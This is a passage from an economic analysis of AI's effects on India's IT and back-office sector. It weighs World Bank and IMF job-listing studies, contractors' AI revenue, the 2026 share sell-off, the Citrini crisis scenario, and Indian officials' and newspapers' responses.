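|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| With AI, billed by the hour | 700 | $24,500 | $18,500 | $6,000 |
| With AI, at the old total price | 700 | $35,000 | $18,500 | $16,500 |
| With AI, renewed at 25% off the old price | 700 | $26,250 | $18,500 | $7,750 |
| With AI, billed by the hour, and the client orders 50% more testing | 1,050 | $36,750 | $27,750 | $9,000 |

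The client benefits from the shorter hours under hourly billing, while under a fixed price the contractor benefits until the contract comes up for renewal and rivals with the same tools offer a lower price. The costs in the table assume that the contractor finds other work for the idle testers or lets them go. If it pays them to sit idle, the hourly contract loses $1,500.

The last row shows the hopeful case, in which clients may order more testing because it is cheaper. To keep the contractor's revenue at $35,000 under hourly billing, this client would have to order 43% more testing than before. Some clients surely would, since most companies have a long list of software projects they have never been able to afford. The main uncertainty about the sector's future is whether clients as a group will order that much more, which depends on their budgets as well as on AI.

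Indian firms are already moving from contracts based on staff numbers to contracts based on results, according to Nasscom, as cited by Policy Circle. Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) quotes Venu Lambu, who runs LTM (formerly LTIMindtree), as saying in October that firms were fighting for traditional large deals at prices that become "a bit unmanageable". He did not blame AI alone, and firms also cut prices when clients have little to spend. The broker Kotak Neo thinks AI's effect on prices is moderating, according to EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026).

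### The World Bank's study of job listings

The most direct evidence on Indian jobs comes from a World Bank (2025) study of 28 million online job listings in South Asia from 2020 to early 2025. Most of the listings were for white-collar jobs in Indian cities, so they are better evidence about the IT sector than about India as a whole.

The economists scored each occupation on exposure and complementarity. Exposure measures how much the skills a job needs overlap with what generative AI can do. Complementarity measures how much the job still needs a person, for instance to meet people face to face or make important decisions. Lawyers and call-centre agents both have high exposure, but complementarity is high for lawyers and low for call-centre agents.

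They then compared listings before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, using an equation of this form:

log(listings) = β × exposure (after the release only) + occupation effect + month effect + error

The occupation effect removes lasting differences between jobs, such as India's need for more programmers than proofreaders. The month effect removes anything that hits all jobs equally, such as a general slowdown. β measures how much further listings fell, relative to the trend, in jobs with higher exposure. The economists also estimated the effect month by month to check whether listings for more and less exposed jobs were already diverging before the release.

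According to Policy Circle's summary of the results, job listings fell by about 20% in the occupations most exposed to AI and least dependent on human judgement, such as software developers, accountants and call-centre agents. Demand for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to demand for machine operators, whose work AI hardly affects. Listings for highly exposed jobs in which AI is more likely to assist workers than replace them, such as those of lawyers and architects, kept pace with listings for less exposed jobs.

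These falls are relative to other jobs. Listings for the most exposed occupations without complementarity grew by 41% on average, while those for the least exposed grew by 96%. Indian employers were therefore advertising more of the most exposed jobs than before, but about 28% fewer than if those listings had also grown by 96%.

In business services, which in South Asia largely means IT and back-office work for foreign companies, jobs grew 35% more slowly than elsewhere after ChatGPT's release, and wages fell by 8% relative to those in other jobs. Entry-level jobs as exposed to AI as a software developer's grew 21% more slowly than those as exposed as an electrician's, but there was no such gap among senior jobs.

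AI may not have caused all of this. The World Bank found that job listings dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have automated much. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. But Indian IT firms also had staff to spare after hiring heavily during the pandemic boom, and American interest rates were rising fast. The month effect doesn't control for a slump that hits programmers harder than electricians.

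The study could also miss larger effects because it ends in early 2025, before AI agents could do long pieces of work on their own. Its measures of exposure were probably already too low, as the economists acknowledge. But the estimates also cannot include new kinds of job that AI might create.

### The IMF's 10%

IMF economists published a similar study in October 2026 using later data, from about 40 million job listings in 19 Asian economies up to April 2026. Employer demand fell by nearly 10% in occupations more exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, and the gap has since stopped growing, according to webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia* (2026).

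Lee explains that the IMF compared occupations within the same country, industry and month. It also accounted for whether people could do a job from home, since remote work was changing hiring over the same period. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had moved together before ChatGPT, but the more exposed ones began to lag in 2024 and 2025.

That timing fits AI as the cause better than the World Bank's sudden drop does. Comparing jobs within the same industry also removes part of the effect of the post-pandemic slump, because a downturn across IT would affect a contractor's programmers and its office caretakers alike. But the same comparison makes the IMF's 10% figure a poor measure of the danger to Indian IT, because the figure could miss the decline of a whole industry. If American clients cancelled contracts because of AI and an Indian firm stopped hiring everyone, from programmers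 to caretakers, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs in its industry would not change.

This may be one reason the World Bank's estimate is twice as large. The two studies also cover different countries and years and classify jobs differently, so the lower figure does not mean the damage has halved.

The levelling-off is the most encouraging part of the IMF's findings. Listings for exposed jobs fell behind around the time AI could handle tasks that take a person an hour, as measured by METR, which tests AI systems. The gap did not widen as AI progressed to day-long tasks. Krishna Srinivasan, the head of the IMF's Asia department, told reporters in Bangkok that AI was "reshaping work more than eliminating it", according to China Daily's *Asia-Pacific urged to ready workers for AI* (2026). His colleague Divya Kirti said employers still wanted people in these jobs, but now sought "workers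 that can use AI to do more", according to Liu (2026), in *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*.

The IMF supports this view with a comparison of firms. About 6% of Asian firms ask for AI skills in their job listings, and these firms have increased their hiring faster than the rest, even in highly exposed occupations. However, a thriving company can more easily afford both new technology and new staff, so AI may not have caused their growth. Their growth is also weak evidence about their suppliers, because an American bank that adopts AI and hires more engineers of its own may need fewer from Infosys.

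The gap is stable but has not closed. Listings for jobs exposed to AI are still about a tenth lower, relative to other jobs, than before ChatGPT. Listings cover only new hires, so the effect on total employment builds up slowly. If a firm that normally replaces 13% of its staff each year hires a tenth fewer people, its workforce shrinks by only 1.3% a year.

### Why Moody's sees no clear effect

In November the rating agency Moody's said AI could both raise productivity and displace workers in countries with large IT and back-office industries. It named India and the Philippines as potentially the most exposed emerging markets, but found "no current clear illustration of either trend" there, as quoted in Daily Pioneer's *AI can bring productivity gains with job risks* (2026).

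The World Bank's findings and Moody's comment can both be right. Moody's made its comment in an outlook for whole economies, where even a serious loss of IT jobs would be hard to see. The sector employs about 1% of India's roughly 600 million workers. If it cut a tenth of its staff, a severe cut for the industry, about 600,000 people would lose their jobs, or 0.1% of the workforce. Job listings react much earlier than total employment does.

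Moody's finding fits neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic view well, since it includes the productivity gains that are supposed to make up for lost jobs.

### AI revenue at the big contractors

The contractors' AI revenue grew fast in July–September 2026, but their total revenue grew slowly. The table uses figures from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), IANS's *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21 pc to Rs 5,132 crore* (2026) and Gandharv's *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (2026). Total growth is in constant currency, and a dash means these reports give no figure.

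| Company | Total revenue, change on previous quarter | AI revenue, change on previous quarter | AI share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | +2.3% | +28.4% | about 6% |
| Infosys | +1.2% | +29% | 10.5% |
| TCS | +0.5% | – | just over 10% |
| Wipro | 0% | – | – |

The companies' shares of revenue from AI are not comparable, because each company decides what counts. HCLTech reports only what it calls "advanced AI", which may be why its share is lowest.

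A weaker rupee made total revenue growth look far better in rupees than it was. HCLTech's revenue rose by 11.5% over the year in rupees but by only 2.2% in dollars, to $3.7 billion, according to HCLTech (2026). TCS's revenue rose by 11.2% in rupees, according to Business Today's *TCS Q2 FY27 results* (2026), and the weaker rupee inflated that figure too.

On 16 October, Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) asked whether AI was bringing in new business or replacing the old. HCLTech's figures give a rough answer. Its AI revenue grew 78% over the year to $219 million, an increase of about $96 million. Its total revenue grew by only about $80 million, so revenue from everything else must have fallen by roughly $16 million, or 0.5%.

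The shift was quicker at Infosys, where AI's share of revenue rose from 8.2% in April–June to 10.5% in July–September. The share from other work fell from 91.8% to 89.5%. Total revenue grew by 1.2%, so revenue from other work fell by about 1.3%.

Such a fall could have several causes. A client may have moved money from an ordinary project to an AI one. AI may have lowered the price of ordinary work. A contractor may have started using AI on an old contract and counted it as AI revenue, in which case only the category has changed. Or clients may have bought less, as Infosys says its retail and high-tech clients did. The accounts don't separate these causes, so total revenue is the safer guide. It was still growing slowly at most of the large firms.

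Some analysts are more optimistic. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight told Business Standard that AI had affected prices and revenue for traditional IT work but was also helping firms protect their margins. HCLTech's operating margin rose by 0.7 percentage points over the year to 18.2%. Vasu also said that banks and high-tech companies were spending more with Indian firms, and that this showed AI had not made IT services unnecessary.

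The figures for banks support his argument. Banks have a lot of code and money to spend on AI, so they should be among the first clients to need fewer contractors, yet revenue from financial clients rose by 7.1% at HCLTech, 4.6% at Tech Mahindra, 3.9% at TCS and 1.3% at Wipro. The steep fall in Infosys's sales to high-tech clients fits his argument less well. High-tech companies build and use AI coding tools themselves, so the fall may be an early sign of what other clients will do, but it may also have come from a few cancelled projects.

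This quarter's hiring figures are weak evidence of AI's effect on the industry. Ramkumar Ramamoorthy, a partner at the advisory firm Catalincs, warned in Business Standard against reading them as a revival, because firms usually hire graduates at this time of year. He also saw no material evidence yet that AI had changed how these companies operate, earn money or employ people.

### The share rout and the Citrini scenario

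Without waiting for such evidence, investors sold Indian technology shares on 4 February 2026, and the Nifty IT index fell by about 6%. Days earlier, the American AI developer Anthropic had released add-ons that let its Claude assistant do legal, sales and other office work. Investors sold software companies' shares around the world, fearing that clients would need fewer programs and fewer people to run them.

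The losses lasted. By 8 October TCS's shares had fallen 35.7% since the start of the year, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). Later that month Vasu said the sector's shares were recovering but still down more than 30–40%. TCS's quarterly profit was 15% higher than a year earlier, so investors were mostly lowering their forecasts of profits in later years. The fall in share prices shows how worried they were, but they may have known no more than anyone else about how clients would use AI.

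Later in February, the investment research firm Citrini Research expressed the fear in "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a thought experiment about what could happen if AI progressed very quickly. *TCS, Infosys, Wipro at risk as AI threatens India’s IT export engine* (Padmanabhan, 2026) describes the part about India and notes that the projections are not forecasts.

In the scenario, an AI coding agent ends up costing little more than the electricity it uses, so clients no longer need cheap Indian programmers and cancel contracts with TCS, Infosys and Wipro at a growing rate. India loses the export income that helps pay for its imports, and the rupee falls by 18% in four months. By early 2028, the IMF has begun "preliminary discussions" with the Indian government.

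The first steps are the kind of thing that could happen, since clients do use AI to bargain. The claim about electricity is weaker, because somebody has to pay for the chips and data centres, as the hyperscalers' debts show, and clients have to pay people to check the AI's work. An agent could still be much cheaper than a programmer, but not almost free.

Lost contracts would lead to a currency crisis only if the loss were very large and sudden. If every foreign client got the 30% discount at once, India's software exports would fall by about $61 billion a year. That would bring the current account deficit to roughly 2% of GDP if added to the FY26 deficit, or about 3.6% if added to the larger deficit of July–September 2026. India ran a deficit of 4.8% in FY13. The rupee then lost about a fifth of its value between May and August 2013, as investors worried about American monetary policy, but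 India got through that without an IMF loan.

But lost exports might not come back, whereas the investors who fled in 2013 could. The calculation also leaves out foreign investors, who would probably sell Indian assets if the country's main services export were collapsing. A crisis like Citrini's is therefore possible, but only if AI displaces contractors much faster than it has so far. Many large contracts last several years, which would spread out the losses and give firms and the government some time to respond.

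### Can the sector adapt?

Companies that adopt AI need help connecting it to old systems, tidying the data, setting limits on what it may do and checking that it works. Indian contractors know their clients' systems well, often because they have maintained them for years. The recent growth in AI revenue shows that clients will pay them for at least some of this work. According to Business Standard, firms told investors that they needed more small, short AI projects, which earn better margins than traditional large deals. Tech Mahindra grew by 7.2%, which suggests that a large contractor can still expand, and the brokerage Motilal Oswal expects AI projects to help sustain that growth.

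AI work could also matter more to total growth as it becomes a larger part of the business. Suppose AI work makes up 10% of a firm's revenue and grows by 30% a year, while the rest shrinks by 2%. Total revenue grows by only 1.2%. After about four years, AI work makes up a quarter of revenue and the firm grows by about 6% a year. This result depends heavily on the rest shrinking by only 2% a year. If better AI made it shrink by 10% a year, the firm would start by losing 6% of its revenue a year.

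Work that contractors lose may stay in India if clients move it to their own capability centres there. AI might encourage the move, since a client that needs 50 engineers instead of 100 may find it easier to employ them itself. The centres have grown quickly, but they are not safe from automation. According to Policy Circle, the World Bank found in April 2026 that hiring had slowed among the affiliates of multinationals and among firms that supply global value chains, which is a warning for both the centres and the contractors.

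A broader case for optimism is that AI could raise productivity. Finance, IT and professional services produce about 23% of the value added in India's economy, according to an Equirus Economics report summarised in IANS's *AI-driven adoption to support India's GDP growth through services sector* (2026). Equirus argues that current AI tools help these industries most, so India should gain more than countries that depend on factories.

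How much India gains from AI depends on who keeps the savings. If an Indian bank uses AI to process loans more cheaply, its shareholders or customers benefit, and most of them are Indian. If an Indian contractor uses AI to test an American bank's software more cheaply and competition forces it to lower its price, the American bank gets most of the benefit. The World Bank similarly says that automation by domestic firms could raise local productivity, while automation by foreign firms could push South Asia out of this kind of work. It saw early signs of the better outcome in 2025, when technology exports grew rapidly while hiring slowed.

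That outcome would be better for shareholders and the balance of payments than for graduates. The World Bank estimates that listings asking for AI skills offer 28% more pay, but Policy Circle notes that a short course will not turn every claims processor into an AI specialist. Only about 5% of workers in the IMF's study change occupation in a year, and Lee reports no visible shift towards less exposed jobs.

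India as a whole has some protection from AI job losses because so many of its people work on farms. The World Bank classifies just 7% of the region's jobs as highly exposed to AI with low complementarity, meaning AI is more likely to replace the workers than help them. But young Indians hope to leave farming for office work, and the IMF warns that the jobs India still has to create are more exposed to AI than those it already has.

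## How did Indian officials and media respond?

The finance ministry, the chief economic adviser, the IT ministry, the RBI and Nasscom are not known to have replied directly to the IMF's warning, though they may have. The closest statement came on 23 October, when a council of Indian regulators and officials called for vigilance about the AI boom. Indian officials had described similar dangers before the IMF did. In January, government economists put the chance of a crisis that could be worse than the one in 2008 at 10–20%. Newspapers mostly covered the IMF's growth upgrade and its AI warning in separate stories.

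### Statements after 19 October

The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, chairs the Financial Stability and Development Council, which coordinates India's financial regulators. Malhotra, Nageswaran and the economic affairs secretary, Anuradha Thakur, attended its meeting on 23 October. The finance ministry said afterwards that the council had stressed the need for vigilance given geopolitical uncertainty and the "AI boom and steep rise in global bond yields", according to Business Standard's *FSDC flags AI boom, rising global bond yields as financial stability risks* (2026).

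AI and bond yields were also two of the three main risks in the IMF's stability report ten days earlier, and the council reviewed the financial sector's defences against the third, cyberattacks. But this overlap is weak evidence that the council was responding to the IMF, because the passage that Business Standard quotes does not mention the IMF, and Malhotra and Thakur had raised the same subjects before the IMF published its report. The passage also does not make clear whether the council was worried about the AI boom, which makes borrowing more expensive, or about a collapse. The newspaper's account of the meeting does not mention IT or back-office firms.

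Officials also spoke on related matters in the weeks after the Business Today story:

- **19 October.** Malhotra and Sitharaman opened a two-day RBI seminar for central bankers on subjects including AI in finance and financial stability. IANS's *RBI's 'Samvad 2026' kicks off* (2026) lists the subjects but reports no remarks about a correction.
- **20 October.** Sitharaman called for an international convention on economic sanctions because of their spillovers to emerging economies, according to Business Standard's *FM Sitharaman seeks global framework to address sanctions fallout* (2026).
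- **30 October.** An article on the news site Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) reported that Nageswaran saw 2026 as a possible turning point like 1991, when India nearly ran out of foreign currency. He did not expect another financial crisis of that kind. He was worried about supply chains in manufacturing, energy and technology.
- **10 November.** The press reported a speech in which Swaminathan J, a deputy governor of the RBI, told bankers in Chennai to treat technology failures as a core risk and to oversee their outside service providers, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Deputy Governor Urges Banks to Strengthen Technology Resilience*.

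Only the deputy governor's speech bears closely on one of the IMF's three risks, and that risk is cyberattacks.

Some earlier statements are also easy to mistake for replies. On 11 September Sitharaman called for safeguards on AI in finance, saying that fraud and cyberattacks could spread at unprecedented speed, according to The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026). She meant the use of AI by banks and other firms, not the price of AI shares. In Bangkok, during the IMF meetings, she praised India's strong economic fundamentals when encouraging Swiss investors to invest in the country, according to Deccan Chronicle's *FM Attends World Bank-IMF Annual Meetings* (2026).

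### The Economic Survey's worst case

Nageswaran's office writes the Economic Survey, the government's annual review of the economy. The January 2026 edition described a worst case in which technological overreach, geopolitical escalation and financial stress combine. According to Storyboard18, an Indian business news site, the Survey gave this scenario a 10–20% chance and said its economic consequences could be worse than those of the 2008 financial crisis.

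They start their argument with the companies that build AI infrastructure, which need many years of funding, depend on a few customers and have promised to build quickly. If one large customer cancels, such a company may have nobody else to rent its data centres to, and it will still owe its lenders.

A correction among these companies would make lenders more cautious. If a geopolitical shock or a trade dispute happened at the same time, cash could become scarce worldwide and capital could stop moving across borders. Governments would then adopt defensive policies, which might include limits on trade or capital outflows. India would suffer even if its own companies had borrowed sensibly, because it needs foreign capital to cover its current account deficit.

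The Survey's 10–20% probability is for several shocks happening together, so the chance of an AI correction, with or without other shocks, should be higher. To use invented figures, if a correction had a 30% chance and half of all corrections coincided with another serious shock, the combined scenario would have a 15% chance, the middle of the Survey's range. The Survey's range is presumably a judgement, since there are too few similar episodes to calculate it from.

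The Survey calls the scenario low-probability, but a 10–20% chance is high for a crisis worse than 2008. If such a crisis cost India 5% of a year's GDP, or about $200 billion, a 15% chance would mean an expected loss of $30 billion, which could justify quite expensive precautions.

The Survey's scenario is much worse than the one in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, which takes at most 0.4 percentage points off global GDP. The two are compatible because the IMF modelled an unwinding of AI investment without a simultaneous war or trade crisis. The Indian government had published its more alarming warning nine months before the IMF's, and had estimated the probability of its scenario.

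### The Survey on jobs

The Survey also examined whether AI was weakening the link between growth and employment, using American professional, business and information services as a stand-in for India's IT sector. Until December 2022, employment in these industries grew with output. After that, output kept growing but employment responded much less.

In what they call a falsification exercise, the economists then looked for the same break in less digitised industries, where generative AI should have had little effect. If the break had appeared there too, its cause would probably have been something that affected the whole economy. They did not find it, which supports their view that AI was responsible.

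However, American companies could produce the same pattern by moving work to India. If a bank in New York replaces 100 local programmers with 100 in Bengaluru, India gains jobs, and the bank's output can grow without a rise in American employment. The falsification exercise does not rule this out, because less digitised industries also have less work they can move abroad. Capability centres expanded quickly over the same period, so the American figures are weak evidence of what AI has done to Indian jobs.

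The Survey is also less pessimistic about jobs than its worst case suggests. It found that "early evidence" from advanced economies offered "some reassurance in the near term", especially for countries with plenty of labour, according to The Federal, an Indian news site. The Survey described a gradual move away from routine office work rather than a sudden loss of jobs, which is close to what the World Bank and the IMF found in job listings.

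Their main proposal was an AI Economic Council to guide the adoption of AI while protecting employment. Such a council might influence how quickly Indian banks or government offices automate, but it could do much less for the IT and back-office sector, because foreign clients decide how much of its export work to automate. It also would not protect India from a sudden loss of foreign capital.

NITI Aayog had published a more specific forecast in October 2025. The Federal reports that in the forecast's worst case, employment in technology services falls from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031, and employment in customer service falls from 2–2.5 million to 1.8 million. NITI Aayog's 2023 figure for technology services is well above Nasscom's current count of 5.95 million for the whole sector, so NITI Aayog must define the industry more broadly. Its figure of 6 million for 2031 therefore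 represents a fall in employment, even though it is close to Nasscom's current count.

Technology services would shrink by 20–25% over eight years, or about 3% a year. Firms could shrink at that rate without layoffs by replacing only some of the people who leave, so graduates would again bear much of the harm.

Industry representatives sounded more confident. In February Sandeep Narula, who chairs a council that promotes Indian electronics and software exports, told The Federal that AI would destroy jobs in some areas and create them in others, with work "shifting from processing to problem solving". He did not estimate whether the new jobs would make up for those lost.

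### Malhotra's five concerns and five priorities

Malhotra set out the RBI's view on 3 October at the Kautilya Economic Conclave, a conference in New Delhi. He named five concerns about the international financial system: overvalued AI shares, high global debt, borrowing by nonbank investors, the growth of private credit, and cyberattacks. All five appear in the IMF's October warnings, which began four days later with Georgieva's speech in Singapore.

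Malhotra thought cyberattacks were the most immediate concern. "It is not that I see any imminent signs of stress," he said, according to IANS, adding that India needed to remain alert. His argument that a correction could bring capital into India was about a correction alone, while the Survey describes capital no longer moving across borders when a correction is combined with other severe shocks.

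He gave AI shares less prominence when he spoke to bankers in August, naming the crisis in West Asia, uncertainty about trade, and cyber risks as the main medium-term risks to India's economy and banks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Geopolitical, Trade Uncertainties, Cyber Risks Major Risks To Financial System* (2026). He was discussing risks to India in August but risks to the whole financial system in October, so the difference does not show that he had changed his mind.

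Business Today's *RBI outlines five priorities for financial stability* (2026) reports that Malhotra also set priorities for policymakers. The fullest account of them, Business Standard's *Today's financial resilience does not guarantee future stability* (2026), does not number them, but they appear to be:

- **Prepare for shocks instead of trying to prevent them all.** The financial system should be able to keep providing services even under severe stress.
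- **Learn how trouble spreads.** Regulators and firms should study how they depend on one another and make scenario analysis central to managing risk.
- **Collect better data.** Information about nonbank institutions, technology and cross-border investments is fragmented.
- **Strengthen the whole system.** Sound banks are not enough if payment systems, technology suppliers or investment funds can fail.
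- **Protect trust while allowing innovation.** AI and digital tokens may make finance more efficient, but people must still be able to rely on payments being final and on money keeping the same value in every form.

Better data would probably help most in preparing for an AI correction. A global fund might lend dollars to both an Indian property company and American data centres. If the data centres default, the fund may refuse to renew the Indian loan. The RBI could anticipate this only if it knew about both the company's debt and the fund's other lending. India's large share of emerging-market private credit makes this information important.

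These priorities describe a well-prepared system, and the newspaper reports no deadlines or budgets for them. Most concern finance, so they offer little to an IT firm whose clients cut their spending.

Thakur argued differently at the same conference, saying that heavy government borrowing and AI investment were increasing demand for capital and pushing up its cost, according to Business Standard's *AI driving up global bond yields, a worry for EMs* (2026). Business Today's *Sharp rise in global bond yields poses huge challenge for emerging markets* (2026) also reports her view that central bank policy and government deficits no longer fully explain bond yields.

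On this view, the AI boom already harms India because Indian companies that want to build factories have to compete for capital with American companies building data centres. A gentle slowdown in AI investment would then help India by making capital cheaper. A crash might not help, because frightened lenders could charge emerging economies higher interest even as demand for capital fell.

### What the authorities have done

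India has taken its clearest precautions against a shortage of foreign currency. Hindustan Times' *Uncertainty now a standing condition of global economy* (2026) reported on 4 October that Sitharaman put the country's reserves at about $766 billion. Foreigners took about $31 billion out of Indian shares between January and October, equal to 4% of those reserves. At that rate, the reserves could cover several years of withdrawals, although India also needs dollars for oil and for repaying foreign loans.

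Some of India's reserves are in effect borrowed. Business Standard's editorial *Global growth resilience* (2026) says India raised a substantial amount of foreign currency in 2026, mainly by attracting bank deposits from Indians living abroad. Savers can withdraw these deposits when they mature, so if many mature during a crisis, India could lose dollars just when it needs them.

The editorial also expresses doubt that the deposits solved the underlying problem, because the RBI had since intervened in the market for currency derivatives. Central banks often do this by promising to sell dollars later. That can support the currency without immediately reducing reserves, but it commits part of them. If the RBI had promised to sell $50 billion, for instance, it would have about $716 billion available for other purposes.

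The table sets out the main steps and proposals, and the danger each could reduce.

| Step | Status | Danger it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Raising deposits from Indians abroad | Done | Shortage of dollars |
| Digital registration for foreign portfolio investors | Discussed on 23 October | Shortage of dollars |
| Cybersecurity strategy for the financial sector | Drawn up by regulators and ministries | Cyberattacks |
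| More frequent meetings of the stability council | Requested by Sitharaman | Slow response to a crisis |
| AI Economic Council | Proposed in January | Job losses from automation |
| AI education and retraining | Proposed by NITI Aayog in 2025 | Job losses from automation |

Making it easier for foreign portfolio investors to register could bring in more money, but they can also leave quickly. The measure would help most in normal times or after a mild correction, but it might make a severe outflow larger. Deposits from Indians abroad are usually harder to withdraw at short notice.

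NITI Aayog recommends teaching AI in schools and universities, attracting Indian researchers back from abroad, and building a national retraining programme. The Federal reports that 44% of top AI researchers work abroad, and that NITI Aayog cites recruitment schemes in China, Britain and Taiwan as models. Retraining could reach far more people than recruiting top researchers, but it needs employers who want the new skills. According to the World Bank, only 5.8% of Indian white-collar job listings ask for AI expertise, and most of those are in Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Chennai and Pune, so workers who retrain in smaller cities might find no suitable job nearby.

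None of the steps in the table would do much about cuts in foreign clients' budgets, the main way a correction would reach Indian IT firms. The government could help these firms find clients outside the United States, or buy more software services itself, but domestic sales are too small to replace lost American business quickly.

### What Indian newspapers put first

Indian coverage largely followed the IMF's schedule. Most of the early stories were about growth, and the stories about a correction came after Georgieva's article on AI. The table compares four pieces, including Hindustan Times' *India weathered global storm better than its peers, says IMF* (2026). It covers only the headline and summary of the Hindustan Times and Business Today pieces.

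| Date | Piece | Put first | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October | Business Standard editorial | Growth in the world and in India | The IT and back-office sector |
| 14 October | Hindustan Times report | India's success compared with its peers | The AI warning |
| 16 October | IANS report | AI as a threat to financial markets | India, including its growth forecast |
| 19 October | Business Today report | Possible harm to India and its IT sector | The growth forecast |

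Business Standard's editorial is the only one of the four to discuss both the forecast and the danger to India. The paper welcomes the forecast but notes that 32 economies now produce 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. It fears that growth has come to depend on a few countries and one industry. It also argues that India gains little from the AI boom and is already losing capital because of it, which has hurt the country's share and currency markets.

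According to the editorial, the IMF's July forecast for Indian growth in FY27 was 6.4%, the same as in January, so the whole net increase of 0.6 percentage points came in October. The October forecast for FY28 was 0.3 points higher than July's. An upgrade that large in a year of expensive oil was bound to make news in India.

Hindustan Times says in its summary that the IMF's observations should end the controversy over India's GDP figures for April–June, which critics said lacked statistical integrity. But the IMF bases its forecasts partly on the government's figures. If those figures overstated growth, the forecast would probably be too high, so a higher forecast cannot settle the dispute. The IMF's comments on India's statistical methods are better evidence, though approving a method does not mean checking every number.

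IANS focused on Georgieva's argument about borrowing and the links between AI companies. It also reported that about 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, rising to 60% in advanced economies, and that she wanted regulators to watch concentrated investments more closely. IANS explained why the IMF was worried, but not what a correction might do to India, which Business Today covered three days later. In November IANS covered the global risk again when Gopinath gave her own warning of a correction.

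News outlets also led with different subjects when they covered the 23 October council meeting. Business Standard began with the AI boom and bond yields. IANS's *FSDC reviews India's macro-financial stability amid rising global uncertainties* (2026) began with plans to encourage investment and capital flows, and mentioned the AI boom in the next paragraph. Both were accurate, since the council had discussed all of these subjects.

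Headlines about Malhotra's speech of 3 October varied even more, and could have made the governor seem confident or alarmed depending on which one a reader saw. According to IANS, India was well placed amid global AI risks. Hindustan Times' *Global debt, AI risks among 5 financial stability threats* (2026) led with the dangers, while *AI investment boom supports markets, but slowdown could trigger sharp repricing* (Dey, 2026) emphasised the possible fall in share prices. Business Today's *‘Next financial crisis may not start in a bank’* (2026) highlighted his remark that a crisis could begin with a cyberattack or a geopolitical event.

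Business Today's headline of 19 October may be just as selective. An IMF official could have spent most of an interview praising India's economy and mentioned the danger to IT firms only in answer to one question. The magazine had also reported the IMF's praise for India's fundamentals that month, so the headline is not evidence that it was generally pessimistic.

The headlines also do not show what Indians thought of the warning. Share prices give a little evidence about investors. Shares in IT firms beat the wider Indian market in October, which does not suggest a panic over those firms. But a monthly figure cannot isolate the effect of one story, and most Indians own no shares.
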